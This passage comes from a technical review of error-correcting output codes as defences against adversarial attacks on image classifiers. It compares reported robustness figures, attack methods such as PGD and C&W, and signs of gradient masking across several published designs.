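The entries of JJᵀ are the inner products of the bits' gradients, so the formula accounts for which bits a single change can move together. The attack finds the d that requires the smallest change to the image while giving the target class the highest correlation, makes that change, and repeats the calculation if the classifier has not yet switched.

On similar coded networks, this attack reached the target class for all 200 images tried from each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and for up to 99% of those from GTSRB. On the same networks, the 2020 attack reached it for 99% of images on CIFAR-10, 73% on MNIST and 93% on GTSRB. The average distortion on MNIST was about the same for both attacks, so the images that had withstood the 2020 attack did not need unusually large changes. The newer attack took 46 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 2,755 for the 2020 attack.

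### Is the extra distortion a real gain?

A code could still help if it forced the attacker to change the image more. Zhang and colleagues reported distortion as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( 255 · √n / ‖δ‖ )

where n is the number of pixel values and 255 the brightest level. A higher ratio means a smaller change, and a gap of D decibels between two attacks corresponds to a factor of 10^(D/20) in distortion. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 38.41 for the coded network under the worst-bit attack and 39.99 for the one-hot network under C&W. The gap of 1.58 decibels is a factor of 1.2.

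| Dataset | Coded network, brightness levels | One-hot network, brightness levels | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| GTSRB | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | 19.5 | 13.9 | 1.4 |

The brightness levels are root-mean-square changes per pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. All the changes to photographs are small. An L∞ attack that changed every pixel value by its full budget of eight levels would have a root-mean-square change of 8.

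The factors are hard to interpret because the success rates differ. Average distortion covers only successful attacks, so an attack that succeeds more often includes harder images in its average. This effect can be large, as when adapted C&W's distortion on GTSRB tripled while its success rate rose from 7.0% to 42.3%. The worst-bit attack succeeded on more GTSRB images than C&W did on the one-hot network, which probably inflates the factor of 1.5. The bias on MNIST is in the opposite direction. The factor of 1.2 on CIFAR-10 is the fairest of the three because the success rates there were nearly equal.

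Even there, the comparison involves two different attacks. Either attack may make a larger change than necessary, so part of the gap could come from a less efficient attack on the coded network. The results in *JMA* suggest that attack efficiency matters. On GTSRB, the 2020 attack on the coded network again caused about 1.5 times the distortion of C&W on a one-hot network. With the newer attack on the coded network, at the same 93% success rate as the 2020 attack, the factor fell to 1.2. *JMA* defines its distortion measure as a root-mean-square value, but its figures agree with those of 2020 only if they are mean squares, so these factors use their square roots.

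When the newer attack succeeded on 98% of the images against both kinds of network, it needed 1.7 times as much distortion to fool the one-hot network as to fool the coded one. Which network looks more robust depends on which attacks one compares. The result does not prove that the code made the network weaker, since the attack adjusts all the outputs at once, which is inefficient against one-hot coding.

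The coded classifiers also had 16 or 32 branches, while the one-hot network had one. A one-hot ensemble of similar size might have required just as much extra distortion to attack, but neither study tested one. Zhang and colleagues called the security gain minor. The factor of 1.2 on CIFAR-10 could reflect a small real gain or none.

### Low probability as a warning

Verma and Swami listed "more meaningful probability estimates" among the advantages of their method. Their classifier tended to have high confidence on unaltered images and low confidence on attacked ones, so a system could refuse to answer whenever the highest class probability fell below a threshold.

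A basic attack does produce low confidence. On CIFAR-10, the worst-bit attack with κ = 0 gave the target class an average probability of 0.546, compared with 0.908 for the true class before the attack. But with κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, however narrowly. Zhang and colleagues raised κ and counted an attack as successful only if it reached the full margin.

| κ | Success rate (%) | Probability left for the true class | Distortion relative to κ = 0 |
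|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | 0.194 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 87.6 | 0.063 | 1.13 |
| 2.5 | 86.3 | 0.024 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 85.1 | 0.005 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 0.001 | 1.43 |

At κ = 5, the target class had an average probability of 0.993, higher than that of the true class on unaltered images. A probability threshold would then reject more unaltered images than attacked ones. An attacker who feared that such high confidence would look suspicious could choose an intermediate value of κ.

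This lowered the success rate by about five points and raised the root-mean-square change from 3.0 to 4.3 brightness levels. The true increase in distortion may be slightly larger, because the images that dropped out were probably difficult ones. However, these runs used only five search rounds of 500 steps, and a longer search might recover the lost successes.

The adapted C&W attack could also produce confident errors, though less reliably. In a 16-bit Hadamard code, the largest possible lead of one class over another is 16. When Zhang and colleagues required a lead of 15, the probability of the target class rose from 0.328 to 0.914, but the attack's success rate fell from 62.3% to 42.3%.

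A probability threshold therefore makes the attack somewhat harder. With the same search settings, C&W reached its target on the one-hot network for every CIFAR-10 image, and the confident attack on the coded network needed 1.75 times as much distortion. That comparison applies a threshold only to the coded network, and a fair test would apply one to both.

### Accepting only exact codewords

Tramèr and colleagues had left open whether it would help to reject every input whose bits do not all match a codeword. Zhang and colleagues did not test this rule, but their results nearly answer the question. When κ is positive, an attack succeeds only if every bit has the target's sign, so the bits exactly match the target's codeword. At κ = 1.5 the attack succeeded on 87.6% of the images, with 1.13 times the distortion it needed at κ = 0.

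Such a small increase is plausible if one change to the image can move several bits together. In the linear calculation above, flipping all eight bits that separate two codewords, rather than just five of them, requires a change 1.26 times as large if the bits' gradients are orthogonal. If every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the change need only be 1.03 times as large.

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, propose a compromise between correction and rejection. Reed-Muller codes are a family of binary codes with a guaranteed minimum distance. Their classifier has a separate network for each bit. It accepts an exact match, corrects the output if it is within a chosen distance of a codeword, and otherwise refuses to answer. If the classifier corrects up to t wrong bits, the probability that it accepts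 a random string of n bits is

|C| · [ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,t) ] / 2ⁿ

where |C| is the number of classes and C(n,i) the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. Because this probability grows quickly, Fentham and colleagues advise against correcting more errors than the task requires.

The table applies the formula to ten classes and a 16-bit code with distance 8. The last column assumes that each bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong on an unaltered image.

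| Wrong bits the decoder corrects | Bits an attacker must flip to reach a chosen class | Random strings accepted | Unaltered images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.015% | 15% |
| 1 | 7 | 0.26% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5 | 10.6% | 0.002% |

Correcting a single bit removes most false rejections, and the attacker must still flip seven of the eight bits. The low acceptance rate for random strings helps against meaningless inputs, such as an image of pure noise, but offers little protection against an attack that aims at a valid codeword.

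Fentham and colleagues tested their classifier with PGD, transferred examples and the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients. They concluded that the method rejects far fewer inputs than a competing method based on adversarial training, and that it suits applications that can tolerate some wrong answers.

### A detector for contradictory bits

Work on codes as detectors has since moved from classification to larger vision tasks. In June 2026, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig published *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*. For semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel, their networks produce a codeword per pixel. For object detection, they produce one per candidate object. The detector checks for contradictions among the bits.

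If the network is unsure between two classes, a consistent output is a mixture of their two codewords. The decoder finds the class probabilities whose mixture of codewords is closest to the actual output. For a Hadamard code, it divides the output's correlation with each codeword by the code length, then finds the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The error vector is the difference between the scaled correlations and this list.

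In the eight-bit example, suppose an image of class 1 has the wrong sign in bit 2 only. The correlations divided by eight are 0.75 for class 1, 0.25 for each of classes 2, 4, 6 and 8, and −0.25 for the other three. The nearest valid probabilities are 0.6 for class 1, 0.1 for each of those four rivals and 0 for the rest, and the absolute differences add up to 1.5. If instead bits 2, 4, 6 and 8, which separate class 1 from class 2, are all undecided, the decoder gives each of these two classes a probability of 0.5 and the error vector is zero. The method can therefore distinguish contradictory bits from ordinary uncertainty, which a probability threshold cannot do.

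One version of the detector averages the size of the error vector over the image. Two others use a small network, trained only on unaltered images, that predicts how large the error usually is at a given level of confidence. The regression version measures how much the errors differ from this prediction. The quantile version counts the pixels or objects whose error exceeds the predicted 85th percentile.

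Görnhardt and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and an attack by Metzen and colleagues that hides cars from a segmentation network. For object detection they used TOG, a family of attacks that add false objects to the output, mislabel real ones or make them vanish. The table shows results for street scenes from Cityscapes with the quantile version, and for everyday photographs from Pascal VOC with the regression version. AuROC is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher anomaly score than a random unaltered one, so guessing scores 50%. The last column gives the share of attacked images that the attack detector flags when it also flags 5% of the unaltered ones.

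| Attack | Task | AuROC (%) | Caught at 5% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | segmentation | 95.9 | 79.3 |
| PGD | segmentation | 96.1 | 82.5 |
| Hiding cars | segmentation | 75.9 | 31.9 |
| Inventing objects | object detection | 94.7 | 83.9 |
| Wrong labels | object detection | 93.8 | 81.9 |
| Vanishing objects | object detection | 70.6 | 1.7 |

Attacks that remove cars or other objects are an obvious danger to a self-driving car, and they are the hardest to detect. Each figure also pools several attack strengths. At the smallest strength on Cityscapes, the AuROC for the car-hiding attack was only 61.3%. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset with 150 classes, all the detectors performed much closer to chance, and the usual measures of uncertainty on a one-hot network did slightly better overall than the Hadamard detector.

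Only part of the benefit comes from the code. On Cityscapes with another segmentation network, a standard uncertainty measure on one-hot outputs had an AuROC of 72.5% over all attacks and noise. Görnhardt and colleagues then trained a one-hot network whose outputs did not have to add up to one, and applied the same test for contradictions. This raised the AuROC to 76.9%. The Hadamard code raised it further to 80.4%, so the code accounts for a little under half of the total improvement.

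None of the attacks tried to evade the detector. They all aimed only to damage the network's predictions, so the results show how well the detector catches an attacker who does not know about it or does not care. An attacker who knows the defence could look for a change that also keeps the anomaly score s low, for instance by maximising

L(x + δ) − μ · s(x + δ)

where L is the usual attack loss and μ sets the importance of staying hidden. The decoder poses no obstacle, since Görnhardt and colleagues point out that all its operations are differentiable. The quantile score counts pixels, which would require a smooth substitute on the backward pass, as in BPDA.

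The geometry of the code also suggests how such an attack could work. An output that matches a wrong codeword exactly has an error vector of zero, and so does every point on the line between two codewords. The confident version of the 2020 attack pushes the output towards an exact match. The regression score might still reveal the attack if the errors were unusually small, so the attacker would have to keep them within the normal range.

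Even the published results show signs of this weakness. On Cityscapes, the AuROC for PGD fell from 99.9% at a medium strength to 91.9% at the highest, though it did not fall on BDD100K, another set of street scenes. Detection of vanishing objects on Pascal VOC also declined slightly at high strengths, which Görnhardt and colleagues attribute to the network predicting background with higher confidence.

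## New codebooks and how their authors tested them, 2019 to 2025

Verma and Swami took their codewords from Hadamard matrices. Most later defences instead use codebooks designed for robustness, either by optimising the columns as well as the rows or by learning the codewords from data. Their inventors reported better robustness than earlier models, but none reported an attack with all the steps that Tramèr and colleagues needed to break the 2019 defence.

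### Columns chosen to differ

Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, optimised rows and columns together. Their error-correcting neural network (ECNN) has 30 bit classifiers for ten classes. To compare two columns a and b, they used the variation of information:

VI(a, b) = H(a) + H(b) − 2·I(a, b)

H(a) is the entropy of the split in column a, which is one bit if the column divides the classes evenly. I(a, b) is the mutual information, which measures how much one split reveals about the other. VI is 0 for identical or complementary columns and 2 bits for two independent even splits. In the ten-class Sylvester code above, columns 2 and 10 agree on eight classes and have a VI of 1.44 bits. Two even splits that agree on six classes have a VI of 1.94 bits.

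An exact search for the best codebook would take too long, so Song and colleagues used simulated annealing. This method makes random changes to a codebook and sometimes accepts a worse one, so that the search does not get stuck. It minimises

Σ 1/d(rᵢ, rⱼ)² + η · Σ 1/VI(cₘ, cₙ)²

where d is the Hamming distance between two rows and η balances the two sums. Two identical columns make the total infinite. Near-duplicates cost much less, since the pair that agrees on eight classes adds 0.48 to the second sum and the pair that agrees on six adds 0.27.

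The choice of columns seems to affect robustness. When Song and colleagues replaced the last 15 columns of a codebook with the complements of the first 15, the distances between rows stayed large, but CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD fell from 71.6% to 31.1%.

In 2019, Verma and Swami had divided the bits among separate networks so that the bits would not fail together, but another of Song and colleagues' results goes against this reasoning. In ECNN, all the bit classifiers train together and share the first eight of nine blocks of layers and the final linear layer. A version with 30 fully separate networks had 8.2 million weights instead of 0.49 million, yet its accuracy under PGD was only 51.1%. Song and colleagues blamed overfitting, and the larger model was indeed less accurate on unaltered images (79.2% against 85.1%).

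### A gain over a broken baseline

Song and colleagues knew of the 2020 attack by Tramèr and colleagues and adopted part of it. They used PGD with a margin loss and avoided the unstable logarithm, but they computed the margin from the class scores after tanh, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had removed the squashing function.

The table compares ECNN with TanhEns16, Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble. The JSMA attack changes one pixel at a time. The PGD budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.04 on CIFAR-10.

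| Dataset and model | No attack | PGD | C&W | Blind-spot | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TanhEns16 | 99.5 | 79.2 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| MNIST, ECNN | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TanhEns16 | 87.5 | 63.1 | 68.0 | 61.3 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ECNN | 85.1 | 71.6 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 84.2 |

The paper's introduction claims improvements of up to 14.8 percentage points on MNIST (under JSMA) and 17.4 on CIFAR-10 (under the blind-spot attack). Under PGD, the gains are 9.2 points on MNIST and 8.5 on CIFAR-10.

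Even these smaller gains say little, because the attack was far too weak for the baseline. It left TanhEns16 with 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Tramèr and colleagues had brought a model of the same family below 5% at the smaller budget of 0.031. To see what this does to the comparison, let r be a model's true robust accuracy and f the share of images on which the attack misses an adversarial example. Measured accuracy is r + f, and the measured gain is

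(r_new − r_old) + (f_new − f_old)

If TanhEns16 is about as fragile as the model that Tramèr and colleagues broke, then r_old is below 5 and f_old is at least 58. An attack that misses 58% of the images on one coded model could easily miss 67% on another, which would produce the 8.5-point gain without any improvement in robustness.

The other baseline was ADP, the ensemble trained for diverse predictions. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.01. In the new test, its accuracy was 2.5% at a budget of 0.04, so the attack worked well on networks with ordinary outputs, but this does not show that the attack works through a tanh decoder.

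### Signs of a failing attack

Song and colleagues' own figures suggest that the main PGD result for ECNN, 71.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.04, is too high. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they ran 200 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, and ECNN's accuracy was 59.6%. Any image that is safe at 0.04 is also safe at 0.03. If both tests used the same trained network, its true accuracy at 0.04 therefore cannot exceed 59.6%, and the reported result is at least 12 points too high. This upper bound is below the 63.1% measured for TanhEns16.

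The C&W result on MNIST is another reason to doubt the evaluation. ECNN had 99.4% accuracy both before and after the attack. As in the 2019 tests, either the attack failed or the test discarded large changes.

Accuracy also changed unevenly with code length. Under PGD it was 49.9% with 15 bits, 50.2% with 20 and 48.5% with 25, then jumped to 71.6% with 30. Song and colleagues suggested that with short codes, several bit classifiers may learn the same features in a different order, so an attack on one transfers to the others. This would explain a gradual improvement better than the sudden jump at 30 bits.

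The saturation that probably protected the 2019 models could also be at work here, depending on the training loss. Song and colleagues add a term, weighted by γ, that was meant to stop the features of one bit classifier from being useful to another. Once all the classifiers share their last layer, the term only rewards each one for being less confident. For bits trained with cross-entropy, they prove that the loss is lowest when the probability p of the correct bit satisfies

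1/p = γ · ln( p/(1 − p) )

The right-hand side is γ times the logit. The main experiments use γ = 0.1, which puts the optimum at a logit of about 10. As shown above, 32-bit software computes the slope of tanh there as exactly zero. The paper also allows a hinge loss, which stops rewarding a bit once its logit reaches 1. The optimum is then a logit of 1, where tanh has a slope of 0.42 and does not block an attack. Measuring the trained network's logits would show which case applies.

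Song and colleagues tried to avoid the decoder in one supplementary test. They ran PGD directly on the bit logits and also tried the adapted C&W attack that Zhang and colleagues had proposed. The model, a variant of ECNN with a different training loss, kept 79.1% accuracy under PGD and 81.5% under C&W, both higher than ECNN's accuracy in the main PGD test. Attacks that avoid the saturated step should reduce accuracy more, so these were probably badly tuned. Song and colleagues suspected the same and left stronger attacks to future work.

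They also extended the code from bits to symbols, so that each column could divide the classes into three or four groups. By their theory, more groups should make the model less robust, because each classifier then reveals more about the class. Measured accuracy under PGD instead rose slightly, from 79.1% with two groups to 80.4% with four, but the attack was too weak for this result to count against the theory.

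### Combining the code with adversarial training

The largest claim concerns adversarial training. At a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues measured the following accuracies under 200 steps of PGD:

| Model | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.9 | 51.9 |
| ECNN | 59.6 | 69.4 |

The combined model beats adversarial training alone by 17.5 points, but ECNN by itself also beats adversarial training, by 7.7 points. Tramèr and colleagues had called a similar result "fairly unlikely" when ADP seemed slightly more robust than an adversarially trained network. Better attacks then reduced ADP's accuracy to zero.

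Adversarial training doesn't automatically repair a defence that masks its gradients, because it depends on an attack that can find adversarial examples during training. Song and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD with cross-entropy as that attack. If the decoder blocks it, the network trains on images that are barely adversarial. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. Attacking the combined model's bit logits would show whether any of the 17.5 points are real.

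Song and colleagues also tested ECNN on 392 altered road signs that other researchers had made to fool a different network. ECNN classified 79.6% of them correctly, compared with 48.2% for an ordinary network. This suggests some resistance to ready-made adversarial examples, but an attacker who trained a substitute network with the same code could probably make examples that fool ECNN more often.

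### An exact search for the best codebook

In 2021, Gupta and Amin replaced the random search with an exact one in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*. Ten classes allow 511 useful columns. They gave each column i a variable xᵢ, equal to 1 if the codebook includes it and 0 if not, and asked a solver to maximise the smallest distance between any two rows. If two columns are too similar, the constraint xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 prevents the solver from choosing both.

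This produces very many constraints, which Gupta and Amin reduced by grouping columns. If every pair of columns in a group conflicts, the single constraint Σxᵢ ≤ 1 replaces all the pairwise constraints. Grouping cut the number of constraints from 11,475 to 695 for ten classes, and from 616 million to about 1.1 million for 18. The ten-class codebook has 20 columns and a minimum distance of 10. The solver proved it optimal under these constraints, although Plotkin's bound would allow a distance of 11.

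Gupta and Amin's upper limit on how many positions two columns may differ in has no effect. It should exclude near-complements, but they derived it from the length of the rows and set it at 17, and a column has only ten entries. Their count of 11,475 forbidden pairs matches a rule without the upper limit. A limit of 7 would have excluded another 2,550 pairs whose bit classifiers learn almost the same split with the labels reversed. It is unclear whether the solver chose any of these pairs.

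Each column has its own network, trained in the ordinary way. The decoder adds up the raw outputs rₗ of the bit classifiers:

score(i) = Σ rₗ over columns where class i has +1, plus Σ (1 − rₗ) over columns where it has −1

Gupta and Amin used the same scores for prediction and attack to prevent gradient masking. Their decoder contains no tanh, so the attacker has no squashing step to avoid. Without that step, however, one very large output can outweigh many correct ones, so the usual guarantee about correcting wrong bits no longer applies.

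They attacked the models with PGD, using 100 steps on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, each with five random seeds. In the table, the random dense code is the same kind of codebook without the optimisation, and the one-per-class code has one network trained to recognise each class.

| Dataset and budget | Optimised code | Random dense code | One-per-class code | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
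| MNIST, 0.2 | 30.0 | 43.5 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 2.8 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 19.2 | 12.8 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.5 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

On MNIST, accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, and the code seems only to raise the budget the attack needs, not to stop it. At a budget of 0.3, the optimised code's accuracy is 4.8%. Verma and Swami had reported 92.9% for TanhEns16 at the same budget, a figure that Tramèr and colleagues did not check. The networks and codebooks differ, but the comparison is a further reason to distrust the older result.

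On CIFAR-10, by contrast, an attack with a budget of 2/255 cut accuracy from about 76% to about 24%, but raising the budget to 8/255 cut it by fewer than eight more points. A small group of images therefore seems almost immune to the attack, which often happens when the gradient vanishes for some inputs.

Cross-entropy, the loss that Gupta and Amin give as an example, could cause this even without tanh. Suppose every bit classifier has a correct output of size 10. Two codewords differ in ten positions, and each position adds about 20 to the true class's lead, for a total of about 200. Softmax then gives the rival class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. With the one-per-class code, the codewords differ in only two positions, so the lead is 40 and the rival's probability is about 10⁻¹⁸. That is still large enough for PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient.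 This would explain why only the dense codes kept their accuracy, but so would real robustness. Repeating the test with the margin loss could distinguish these explanations.

Gupta and Amin believed they were the first to achieve robustness through codebook design without adversarial training, although Verma and Swami had claimed such robustness in 2019. Gupta and Amin were more cautious about the tests, and called for mathematical guarantees and for attacks that use only the predicted class. They also planned to train individual bit classifiers on attacked images, as Philippon and Gagné did two years later.

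### Codewords as fixed targets

*Hadamard's Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Hoyos, Ruiz and Chávez, 2021) returned to Hadamard codewords. The network has no softmax or tanh. It learns to output the codeword of the correct class by minimising the mean squared error, and the decoder picks the codeword with the smallest error. Hoyos Ibarra's doctoral thesis, *Ataques adversarios a sistemas de visión* (2022), describes the method and its tests at length.

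Hoyos Ibarra tested the code with the standard attacks in the Foolbox software library, using their default settings and perturbation budgets from 0 to 1. On MNIST, he ran FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD without a random start, and in some cases the code was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives. He also ran six white-box attacks, including C&W, on larger photographs from 64 classes. He compared the code with an undefended network and several networks that used defensive distillation. The thesis calls distillation the best defence in the literature, although Carlini and Wagner had broken it in 2016.

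Many of the tested attack budgets are too large to separate good defences from bad ones. From an L∞ budget of 0.5 upwards, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey image, so true accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class. That limit is 11.35% on MNIST and 1.6% for 64 equally common classes. The thesis nevertheless ranks the models at these budgets, and reports, for example, that on MNIST codewords with entries of −5 and 5 are more robust than those with 0 and 1 from 0.5 upwards.

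That comparison also raises a suspicion of gradient masking. Stretching and shifting a network's outputs in the same way as the codewords leaves the nearest codeword unchanged for every image, so larger entries give no protection by themselves. But they do inflate the numbers an attack works with. With entries of 0 and 1, a perfect output has a mean squared error of 0.5 from each wrong codeword. With −5 and 5 the error is 50, and with −25 and 25, which the thesis used for the photographs, it is 1,250. An attack that applies softmax and cross-entropy to errors this large would lose its gradient, much as happened with distillation.

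The Max-Mahalanobis centre defence, which Pang and colleagues published in 2020, is close to this design. Its target vectors μᵢ have real-valued entries, and the classifier picks the one nearest to the network's feature vector g(x). The original tests treated the negative distances as logits and attacked them with cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which again gives the other classes probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷. As mentioned above, they cut the defence's accuracy to under 0.5% by attacking the distances.

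Their attack instead minimised the squared distance to one wrong target t:

‖g(x) − μₜ‖²

The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is 2(g(x) − μₜ), so it is large when the features are far from the target, where the softmax gradient vanishes. Tramèr and colleagues targeted every wrong class in turn on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031.

The same attack applies unchanged to the Hadamard defence, because μₜ is the codeword of class t. For ECNN, one could minimise the distance between the bit logits and a scaled codeword, then check each image on the real decoder. Neither test appears to have been published.

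To save time, Hoyos Ibarra built the photograph models from pretrained networks and trained only the last layers, so the models computed most of their features in the same way as an undefended network. This gave them a further weakness, because an attacker could alter an input until its internal features match those of a real image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as an effective way around many defences that detect adversarial examples. The output code cannot help against a close match, because the coded layers receive nearly the same numbers as they would for the real image.

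Hoyos Ibarra also tried salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. The coded models lost no accuracy at any noise strength, while the other models lost some. This noise is closer to the random errors that codes were designed to correct, so the result is more plausible than those for the white-box attacks, but it is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who follows gradients.

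### Codes learned from data

Wan, Alpcan, Viterbo and Kuijper presented *Efficient Error-Correcting Output Codes for Adversarial Learning Robustness* at a communications conference in 2022. *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) lists it among recent studies of codes as a defence against attacks such as FGSM, PGD and C&W. Chou and Chen's own method does not use a hand-made codebook.

Chou and Chen start with contrastive learning, in which a network sees two altered copies of each image, for instance with different crops, and learns to give them similar outputs. They add a penalty when two output positions behave alike across many images, which serves the same purpose as column separation. The codeword of a class is then the average output for its images, so its entries are real numbers. They built three models in this way:

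- ACL-PF fixes the codebook after the first stage and then fine-tunes the network.
- ACL-CFPC recomputes the codebook during fine-tuning and pushes the two most similar codewords apart.
- ACL-TFC takes the finished codebook from ACL-CFPC and trains a new network on it from scratch.

The decoder measures the cosine similarity between the output and each codeword, and then applies softmax to the results. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with ten classes no class can have a probability above 0.45. This prevents the overconfidence that affects the Max-Mahalanobis scores.

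| Dataset and attack | Ordinary network | Contrastive learning only | ACL-PF | ACL-CFPC | ACL-TFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 86.3 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 4.6 | 20.0 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| GTSRB, none | 92.0 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 57.9 |
| GTSRB, FGSM | 36.8 | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 33.3 |
| GTSRB, PGD | 1.8 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 13.0 |

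Most of the improvement is against the one-step FGSM. Under PGD, two of the three models keep less than 5% accuracy on both datasets, and on GTSRB they do worse than contrastive learning without a code. ACL-TFC is more accurate under PGD but classifies only 57.9% of the unaltered road signs correctly. It does best on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with 82.3% accuracy under FGSM and 35.1% under PGD. This 47-point gap suggests that the gradient at the original image doesn't reliably show which changes will fool the model. More PGD steps or restarts might lower the 35.1% further.

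Chou and Chen do not state the perturbation budget, the number of steps or the attack's loss function, so no one can compare their figures with those of other defences. They also did not test any earlier output code as a baseline. Like Verma and Swami six years earlier, they suggested adding adversarial training but did not try it.

### Which designs have outsiders tested?

Independent researchers have examined the 2019 defence several times, including with the white-box attacks described above. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested it against attackers who cannot see inside the model, because neither Verma and Swami nor Tramèr and colleagues had considered such attackers. Independent researchers do not appear to have published an attack on any of the five later designs, including that of Wan and colleagues. The main results for the four of these in the table do not include any from AutoAttack,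 an automated suite of attacks.

The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 under PGD, as first reported unless the last column says otherwise.

| Design | Source of the code | Budget | Accuracy (%) | Did the attack avoid squashing? | Independent re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard ensemble, 32 bits (2019) | rows of a Hadamard matrix | 0.031 | 57.4 | no | yes, under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres (2020) | fixed real-valued vectors | 0.031 | 24 | no squashing, but softmax saturated | yes, under 0.5% |
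| ECNN (2021) | simulated annealing | 0.04 | 71.6 | only in a test of a variant | none found |
| Integer-programming code (2021) | exact search | 8/255 | 16.5 | no squashing in the decoder | none found |
| Hadamard code with squared error (2021) | rows of a Hadamard matrix | 0 to 1 | MNIST and photographs only | no squashing in the decoder | none found |
| Contrastive code, ACL-TFC (2025) | learned from images | not stated | 14.5 | not stated | none found |

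## A separate network for every bit: the 2023 retest

In a 2023 preprint, Philippon and Gagné tested output codes with attacks modelled on those of Tramèr and colleagues. They suspected that earlier code defences had failed partly because the bit classifiers shared layers, so that one change to the image could corrupt many bits at once. So they gave each bit its own network. Without adversarial training, their best model kept 26.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, where the 2019 defence had kept less than 5%. This figure is better supported than those for the other redesigned codes, but a more thorough attack would probably lower it.

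### One, two or four bits per feature extractor

A feature extractor is the part of a network that turns pixels into more abstract features, which the last layers use to make a decision. In the main design, each bit has its own complete network, with 11 convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and a final layer with a single output. Philippon and Gagné also built versions in which two or four bits share the first nine layers, and only the last two convolutional layers and the output are separate for each bit.

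The 16-bit version with four bits per extractor has four extractors, like Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble. For longer codes, Verma and Swami still used four networks, whereas Philippon and Gagné added extractors, so their 64-bit code with four bits per extractor has 16.

Gupta and Amin had tested fully separate networks as a code defence in 2021, and so had Song and colleagues, though Song and colleagues' weak attack had favoured shared layers. Philippon and Gagné believed that they were the first to run such a test.

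For comparison, Philippon and Gagné trained a single ordinary network with the same layers and ten outputs, and ensembles of 6 and 16 such networks. An ensemble adds up its networks' softmax probabilities and picks the class with the largest total. Going by the layer sizes, each network has about half a million weights, so the ensemble of 16 and the 16-bit code with separate networks both have about 8.1 million. Any difference in their results can't be due to size.

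### Codebook, training loss and decoder

The codebooks are the random ones described above, with limits on the distance between rows and between columns. Philippon and Gagné draw the rows one at a time, then replace randomly chosen rows until the columns are also far enough apart. At all three lengths (16, 32 and 64 bits), any two rows differ in at least half of their positions.

Each bit classifier trains on a hinge loss:

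loss = max(1 − a·z, 0)

Here a is the correct bit, +1 or −1, and z is the logit. If the correct bit is +1, a logit of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5, a logit of 0.3 has a loss of 0.7, and any logit above 1 has a loss of 0. The loss therefore does not push logits into the range where tanh saturates.

The decoder gives class k the score

hₖ = Σ aₖⱼ · tanh(zⱼ)

and picks the class with the largest score. For given logits, this is the same class that Verma and Swami's decoder would pick. But the new decoder has no maximum with 0 and no logarithm before the softmax, so the attacker's gradient passes through fewer steps that can destroy it.

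With these changes, even plain PGD reduced the accuracy of the new 16-bit model with four bits per extractor to 8.4% on CIFAR-10. Verma and Swami had reported 51.5% for their similar model at the same budget. The codebooks, training and attack settings also differ, but the comparison supports the view that gradient masking had inflated the 2019 results.

### What the attack labels mean

Philippon and Gagné ran only white-box, untargeted attacks, on 2,000 random test images. They used FGSM, PGD and C&W, and marked the adaptive versions of these attacks with three labels, which they also combined.

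| Label | Change to the attack |
|---|---|
| cw | uses Carlini and Wagner's margin loss instead of cross-entropy |
| es | returns the last altered image that fooled the model, instead of the image after the final step |
| + | attacks a version of the model without tanh, or, for an ordinary ensemble, without the softmax in each network |

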